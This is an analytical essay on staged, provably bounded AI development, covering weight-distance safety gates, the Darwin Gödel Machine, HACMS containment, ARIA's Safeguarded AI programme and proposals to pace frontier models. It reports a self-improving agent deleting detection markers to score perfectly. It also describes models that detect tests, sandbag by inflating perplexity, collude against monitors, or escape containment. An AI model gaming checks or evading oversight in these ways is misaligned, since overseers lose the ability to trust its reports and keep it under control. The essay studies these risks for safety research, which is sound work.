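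Both projects have unusually favourable conditions. A proof checker or compiler has an exact mathematical specification, and its world model is little more than a description of a processor. People also designed every version so that they could prove things about it, whereas a trained network's successor is a new set of weights.

### Safe distances for changes in weights

One small training step changes a network only slightly. If the old weights are safe by some margin, new weights close enough to them should be safe too. Scrivens (2026) bases a safety gate on this idea in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*.

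One of the experiments uses a simulated robot that has to steer past three obstacles, with a controller of 240 weights. Let m be the margin, the least room the robot has to spare. Let L be the sensitivity, the furthest the robot's path can move for each unit of change in the weights. The robot stays clear of the obstacles if the weights move by less than

r = m / L

In one case m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was about 0.0073. The gate accepts any new weights within a distance r of the old ones, a region Scrivens calls a ball. Measuring the distance takes about 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the robot's journeys takes 410 milliseconds. The gate accepted 500 small random changes in a row, and none was unsafe.

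To move further, the system picks the best weights it has found inside the ball, tests them in full and draws a new ball around them. After ten rounds the robot performed about 10 per cent better. In the run Scrivens shows in detail, its margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, so later balls tended to be smaller.

Scrivens contrasts this with 18 classifiers trained to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. One soon rejected every change, which stopped all improvement. The others kept letting unsafe changes through, including a network that had classified every training example correctly. With a 1 per cent chance of accepting an unsafe change at each step, the chance of accepting none in 500 steps is less than 1 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the classifiers judged random changes about 30 times larger than those in the 500-step run, and the ball accepts practically nothing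 at that size.

### What "zero violations" depends on

Scrivens reports no unsafe acceptances for robot controllers with between 84 and 17,408 weights, and calls this guarantee unconditional because it uses calculated limits on L rather than estimates. For the largest controller, the calculated limit is 6,533 and the estimate is 8.5. The calculated limit therefore gives a ball nearly 800 times smaller than the estimate would, with a radius of about 0.00003, so the proof still holds but covers only very small changes.

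Even this proof is conditional. The margin comes from simulating a fixed set of 50 journeys, so the result does not cover any other journey. As Scrivens outlines it, the calculation also tracks how small changes grow along the path of the original controller. A complete proof would have to bound the sensitivity at every set of weights in the ball, not only at its centre.

When the system used estimates, the gate did not always reject unsafe changes. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to avoid two obstacles while it improved. The gate accepted no unsafe changes in four runs, but in the fifth it accepted six out of 400 checks. Without the obstacles, "safe" meant only that the arm's average reward stayed above −20. Under that definition, the margin was almost bound to grow as the arm improved, though Scrivens finds this growth remarkable.

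The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training about 1.26 million added weights for 200 steps. The gate accepted 158 steps, or 79 per cent, because they stayed inside the current ball. At the other 42 steps, it tested the model on ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. The gate therefore rejected none of the 200 steps.

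Passing all ten prompts would show only that the model fails on less than about 26 per cent of the prompts an attacker might type, even if the ten were drawn at random from them. When Scrivens repeated the training with 50 prompts, the gate accepted 151 steps without a test and tested the model at the other 49. The model failed 20 of those tests, and at the end of the run it did not meet the test's standard for safety.

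The radius is also hard to justify for a language model. For the robot, the margin is a distance in space, and the path moves smoothly as the weights change. For the language model, Scrivens sets the margin at 1.0. This appears to be the share of prompts that the model handled safely, since the unsafe model scored 0.98, or 49 out of 50, at the end of the longer test. That share can drop suddenly when one answer changes from refusing to complying. A model that barely refuses all ten prompts gets the same margin as one that refuses them firmly, so the margin doesn't show how much the weights can safely change.

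Scrivens acknowledges, reasonably, that the guarantee for the language model depends on estimated sensitivities and that the experiment tests the mechanism, not the quality of the safety test. The method saves a lot of testing, and its principle is sound for small controllers, where engineers can measure the margin. For the language model, "zero violations" means that 42 tests of ten prompts each found no violations.

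### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most recent self-improving systems do not rely on proof. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a language-model coding agent that edits its own code. The system picks parents from an archive of agents, has each parent modify itself to produce a new agent, and tests the new agents on programming tasks. Because the archive keeps more than the best agent, an unpromising version can lead to a good one several changes later. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

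Schmidhuber's machine would probably have made none of these changes, because nobody knows how to prove that an edit to a language model's tools will raise its score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says the new system relaxes the demand for proof to "empirical validation". That made self-improvement practical, but the scores measure only how well an agent did on the tasks it was tested on.

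A score may even be a poor guide to further improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between how well an agent does on coding tasks and how good its descendants are. Their system therefore rates an agent by a measure based on all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

The bigger problem for safety is that an agent can raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine asked it to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these claims. An attempt to prove that the agent made no false claims would have failed, provided the specification described the claims themselves and not the markers.

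Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how the system maintains the archive or chooses parents, although the developers suggest allowing this in future. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, some other systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A fixed safety check on such a system would have to be outside everything the system can edit.

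A developer could use benchmark scores to choose a successor that performs well, and require a proof only that it keeps the safety constraints. The original Gödel machine requires a proof that a change is *better*, which is hard to get and unnecessary for safety. A town could test a hundred candidates for its next tank controller and pick the one that uses the least electricity, but install it only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the level stays between 7 and 100. If the trials were misleading, the town would pay too much for electricity, but the tank would not flood as long as the proof's assumptions held.

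## What a limited demonstration must show before later designs can rely on it

A fixed checker can keep a series of tank controllers safe, but a tank controller is much simpler than an AI that designs other AIs. In 2013 Omohundro proposed building up to such an AI in stages, first building systems limited enough to be proved safe, then using them to design and verify less limited ones. Omohundro called this the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy and compared it to building a stone arch. A half-built arch falls down, so builders lay the stones over a wooden form and remove the form once the arch can stand by itself.

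The early systems would mainly construct safety proofs for their successors and model human values and forms of government for the later systems to respect.

### The strategy as an induction

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for the first case and that, whenever it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Here the statement is that system number n keeps its constraints.

- **Base case.** System 0 keeps its constraints.
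- **Step.** If system n keeps its constraints, so does any system n + 1 that people build with its help.

The base case requires a proof about one working system, even a small one, with a world model that somebody has compared with the real world.

The inductive step is harder. A single argument can cover every tank controller, as in ordinary induction, because they all have to meet the same specification. But Omohundro's successors are *less limited* than their predecessors, so their constraints change. A system that may only write proofs needs a different specification and world model from one that may run a pumping station. People have to supply the specification and world model at each stage, and no theorem can establish in advance that they will get them right.

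Each stage therefore brings new assumptions. If each stage has an independent 5 per cent chance of adding a false one, the chance that ten stages in a row add none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The risk from an assumption that all stages share, such as the soundness of the proof checker, doesn't grow with the number of stages, but if that assumption is false, every stage loses its guarantee.

People don't have to trust system n's mathematics at this step, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. But system n must do no harm while it works, and it must not control the specification. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can make the proof easy by writing a specification that requires very little. Omohundro's second job for the early systems is therefore much riskier to delegate than the first, because no program can check whether a model of human values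 is right.

Even a perfect induction guarantees only safety. System n may be too weak to find the proof that system n + 1 needs, and then the series stops. The series stays safe only if nobody builds system n + 1 without that proof.

### Seven requirements

There is no agreed standard for the first system in such a series. Seven requirements seem to follow from the induction and from how existing guarantees have failed.

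1. The bound must not come from watching the system. "The pump delivers at most 5 units" is a fact about the pump. "The controller has never ordered more than 5" describes the past of one controller, and its successor will behave differently.
2. A theorem must cover every output. One failure in a million may be acceptable if failures are accidents, but a stronger system, or somebody using it, could search for that one.
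3. The developers must list their assumptions, and somebody must try to make each one false. For the tank, an engineer could feed the sensor a wrong reading or look for a second way to start the pump.
4. The system must do useful work, and the developers must measure what the bound costs. A computer that nobody switches on is safe but teaches nothing. The customer-service barrier of Sankar and colleagues is a good model here, because they reported how many tasks the agents completed with and without it.
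5. The bound must survive retraining, new tools and connection to other systems. Suppose a town connects two pumps to one tank, each with its own controller and a limit of 5 units. Both limits still hold, but a tank at level 95 can now reach 105.
6. Outsiders must be able to match the certificate to the deployed system. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, points out that people who did not do the verification need a good reason to believe that the proof is about this system and not some other one. A certificate could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and weights, which changes if a single weight does. The outsiders would also need evidence that the machine is running the version with that fingerprint.
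7. The check must reject a faulty system that somebody has built to test it. In Scrivens's first experiment with a language model, the gate rejected none of 200 steps, and a gate that accepted everything would have done the same. The fault should be subtle, such as a tank controller with its upper threshold at 96 instead of 95.

The sixth requirement matters most between parties who don't trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to nuclear treaties. Countries could ratify several of these treaties partly because each side could check what the other was doing.

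### Hackers against a verified helicopter

The best precedent for such a demonstration is a programme from outside AI, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether formal methods could keep hackers out of real vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

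Before the work began, a team of professional hackers had six weeks to attack the vehicles, using all the source code and documents. They found serious weaknesses in every one. They took over the quadcopter in flight by making it stop accepting its operator's commands and then crashing the operator's computer.

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new version was free of memory errors, ignored any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The hackers had another six weeks but could not break in. The new version did slightly less than the old one, and had about 80 per cent of the navigation between satellite waypoints in place.

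The second phase is more relevant to AI. The researchers added an unverified camera program, which ran on Linux in one seL4 compartment while the critical code ran in another. They then gave the hackers full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, so they could run any program there. After six weeks the hackers had not escaped the compartment or disturbed the flight controls. In one test the hackers attacked from inside the compartment during a flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying. In a separate test flight, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

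An AI could take the place of the camera program, and the same proof would cover it.

The failed attacks support the proof's assumptions, but this evidence goes out of date. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals mentions that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A similar model might find a flaw the hackers missed. HACMS also excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have defeated some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

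This table compares HACMS with three other demonstrations on five of the requirements.

| Demonstration | Source of the bound | Theorem for every output? | Useful work | Retraining and new tools | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS quadcopter, second phase | Separate seL4 compartments | Yes, for anything run in the Linux compartment | Normal flight | Holds for any new program in that compartment | The hackers broke into the original |
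| Containment layer for PocketFlow | A policy on four kinds of action | Yes, for actions that go through the layer | Two small example agents | Holds for any model; new kinds of action need a new proof | A check with planted errors, which an empty guarantee passed |
| Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* | Documents left out of training | No | General test scores as good as without the filter | Retraining restores some knowledge; a supplied passage restores the answers | An unfiltered model for comparison |
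| Scrivens's gate for a language model | Distance between old and new weights | No | 200 steps of fine-tuning | Covers only small changes to the weights | None in the ten-prompt run |

The first two demonstrations have theorems because they limit the software around an untrusted component rather than the component itself. The other two try to limit the model itself, and neither has a theorem about what the model will write. HACMS comes closest to meeting all seven requirements, but the component it contained was a camera program that would not have tried to break out before the hackers took it over.

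### What later designs can reuse

The argument for trusting a proof checker still holds when a stronger system starts to use it. Later designs can also reuse verified components. According to Fisher and colleagues, the existence of seL4 and the CompCert compiler was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS.

Methods can carry over to later designs even when proofs don't. A theorem about the quadcopter's software does not apply to a helicopter with different software, but Boeing's engineers could use the same tools on the helicopter, and its flight tests took place 18 months earlier than planned. Specifications carry over best when they describe outcomes. The requirement that "the level stays between 7 and 100" applies to any controller, but a rule about how one network's units behave can't be applied to a network with different units.

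Dalrymple and colleagues expect this reuse to make verification cheaper than testing in the long run, because developers must repeat the full set of tests for each new system. If testing cost £2 million per system, and verification cost £10 million to set up plus £500,000 per system, verification would become cheaper overall with the seventh system. This assumes later systems are similar enough to use the same specifications, which is less likely if each is much more general than the last.

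Assumptions about the surroundings are the hardest part to carry over to later designs. Some, such as that the pump delivers at most 5 units, are true however capable the system is. Others are true only because the system is weak. For example, it may be safe to assume that the operator will not disconnect the cut-off if the controller is simple, but not if it can write persuasive messages. Developers could mark which assumptions depend on the system being weak, so that the builders of the next system know which to test again.

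The checker's soundness is partly an assumption of the second kind, because a system that tries more proofs is more likely to come across a hidden flaw in the checker.

Some failures can't happen in a weak system. A system that can't tell a test from real use can't save its bad behaviour for real use, and copies of a system that can't recognise each other can't cooperate against a monitor. Studying such systems for longer won't show people how a stronger one would do these things.

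### Does a harmless system test anything?

This suggests an objection to the whole strategy, namely that a demonstration on a system too weak to be dangerous tests nothing that matters. If the first system couldn't have escaped even without containment, its failure to escape while contained is not evidence that the containment works.

Some bounds don't depend on how capable the AI is. The theorem behind a containment layer covers any AI that acts through the layer, so nobody has to prove it again when a stronger AI replaces a weaker one.

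That answers the objection for the theorem, but the objection is largely right about the assumptions. HACMS offers a partial remedy, which is to test the containment with a skilled attacker. The hackers in its test were far more dangerous than the camera program they replaced. Developers could likewise put the strongest available AI inside a containment layer meant for a much weaker one and tell it to break out. They would need to be sure that the test itself was isolated, as Anthropic's security tests in 2026 were not. Even then, the test would not show that the layer could hold a future system stronger than any attacker available now.

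The reply also offers little support for limits on what a system is inclined to do. The proofs about quantilizers and the agent in a sealed room depend on how the system makes its choices, which developers would have to establish again for each successor.

### An AI that only proves theorems

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a candidate for the first system. It would interact only with a formal theorem prover and could only add proved facts to a library. It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the rest of the world and would never learn to talk to people about anything else. It could do much of the expert work that makes verification expensive today.

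A language model would translate statements from the mathematical literature into formal language, and a second model would try to prove them. If a translated statement could be proved and was as useful in other proofs as the original, it would count as a correct translation and become training data. Both models should then improve together. This test can accept a wrong translation, since a statement slightly weaker than the original may also be provable and useful.

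The proposal fits the scaffolding strategy well because the system does exactly the work that the induction step needs. It also lets people tightly limit the information they take from the system. If they ask whether a statement is true and keep only the checker's verdict, they get one bit per proof, even if the proof is 100,000 lines long. They lose this advantage when they ask for a program, because they have to take out the whole program to run it. Its specification then has to rule out everything harmful it could do.

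The computer science literature covers networks, operating systems and how people break into them. A system that has read all of it would know a good deal about its own surroundings, though not much about the people in them. This weakens the claim that such a system would know little about the world.

The proposal is also out of date, because general-purpose models, which are trained on far more than mathematics, now write proofs extremely well. A developer who wants a prover with little knowledge of the world would have to train one from scratch, and it would probably be a worse prover. A developer who uses a general-purpose model instead has to rely on the narrow interface alone.

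### Specialists made from a stronger AI

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from the opposite situation, in which developers already have a powerful AI that nobody understands. Drexler aims to use this AI to make safer systems before anyone knows how to control it. MDL stands for "minimum description length", the size of the shortest description of something.

1. The developers ask the powerful AI to rewrite itself as the smallest system that can still learn well. Facts about the world take up space and are easy to teach later, so the small system should leave them out.
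2. They teach copies of this small learner one subject each, from material that people have checked.
3. They can shrink each specialist again, keeping only what it needs for its subject and removing its ability to learn.
4. They restart each specialist from the same saved state for every task, so it can't build up knowledge from one task to the next.
5. They combine specialists into larger systems. For engineering, one might discuss a design with the user, another turn the discussion into a specification, and others propose and test designs.

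The size limit means that a learner that fits into 10 megabytes can't contain a gigabyte of facts that don't compress. Drexler argues that a plan for acting on the outside world also needs many such facts, so a minimal learner has no room for such a plan. But 10 megabytes can hold more than 3,000 pages of text, at about 3 kilobytes a page. The argument therefore depends on the learner being close to the smallest possible, and by Chaitin's theorem nobody can prove this in general for a large program. The developers also have to rely on the powerful AI to do the shrinking honestly. Drexler suggests starting again from an earlier, unproblematic version if they have doubts.

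Drexler admits that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a specialist might work out from the material it studies. Several safe specialists could also make a dangerous system when combined. Drexler says that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves.

The theorem prover seems the better first demonstration. A small program can check everything the prover produces, whereas a design for an aircraft or a drug is only as safe as the world model used to test it. Drexler's restarts would be useful for either system and are much easier to verify than the contents of a network.

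### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a proof of concept for the approach in Dalrymple's 2024 programme thesis, which centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the effects of another AI's actions and let it act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. The final demonstration would show an AI running a system such as an electricity grid or a supply chain better and more reliably than existing methods, with a proven limit on the risk.

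Dalrymple hoped that this would change what governments and companies thought possible. If they believed that AI with guarantees could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years, and meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI, it would be rational for them to agree to use powerful AI only with such guarantees. ARIA (2025) described the purpose as establishing "the viability of a new, alternative pathway" for AI research.

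ARIA set aside £18 million of the £59 million budget for one non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. It offered another £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains.

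In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon provide many of the abilities the award was meant to create, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected no applicant. ARIA put the money into verification tools instead.

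ARIA later dropped the next round of funding for grids, supply chains and similar applications too. According to its programme page, it did so because powerful AI with dangerous uses had become openly available, which the plan had assumed would not happen. A gatekeeper protects little if anyone can download a comparable model and run it without one. Ammann added in a May 2026 thesis that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that hackers can't break.

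ARIA is therefore returning to the question HACMS investigated, and Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. This time, AI will write most of the proofs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) argues for trying again because HACMS showed what verification could do but cost too much to repeat for everything society depends on. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

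Under ARIA's call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. The developers build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and the developers spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. According to the call, the attacks are necessary because a specification may be incomplete, the developers may have overlooked a route of attack, and the assumptions may fail in use. This puts the third requirement into practice. The attackers' reports would be more informative if ARIA sometimes planted a flaw to see whether the attackers found it.

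The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and ARIA's programme page describes their aims but no results. If they succeed, they will show that AI can produce verified software quickly and cheaply, which would supply many of the parts a provably limited AI needs. The 2024 plan was meant to show that such an AI can do valuable work, and these projects will not show that. Even in cybersecurity the benefit would be limited, since the call estimates that only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone, without tricking people or tampering with suppliers.

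### Limits that rest on measurement

In late 2026 the leading AI companies also proposed advancing in stages, but with measurements where Omohundro wanted proofs. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

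This has the same structure as the induction. But "adequate safeguards" is a judgement, and somebody also has to measure how capable a system is. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model gives the next two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric average is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

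Perplexity is easy to compute and allows comparisons between companies, but it would not meet the first requirement because it is measured by observing the model. A model could also hide its ability by raising its perplexity. If it always gave half of its probability to a nonsense word, a perplexity of 4 would double to 8 with no loss of ability. Inspectors would notice this, but they might miss a subtler method. A model that gains access to new tools, such as a laboratory or a bank account, can also do far more with the same perplexity.

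Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made related criticisms on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's performance on tasks without making it better at predicting text.

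In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

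Waiting gives people time to look for problems, but it doesn't by itself put a bound on how often a model fails. Suppose testers can run 10,000 trials a day and find no failures. By the 3/n rule, 14 days of testing would show that the model fails on fewer than about one in 47,000 inputs like those in the tests, and 90 days would lower this to one in 300,000. Neither figure would apply to a model that detected the tests, or to a stronger model it later helped build.
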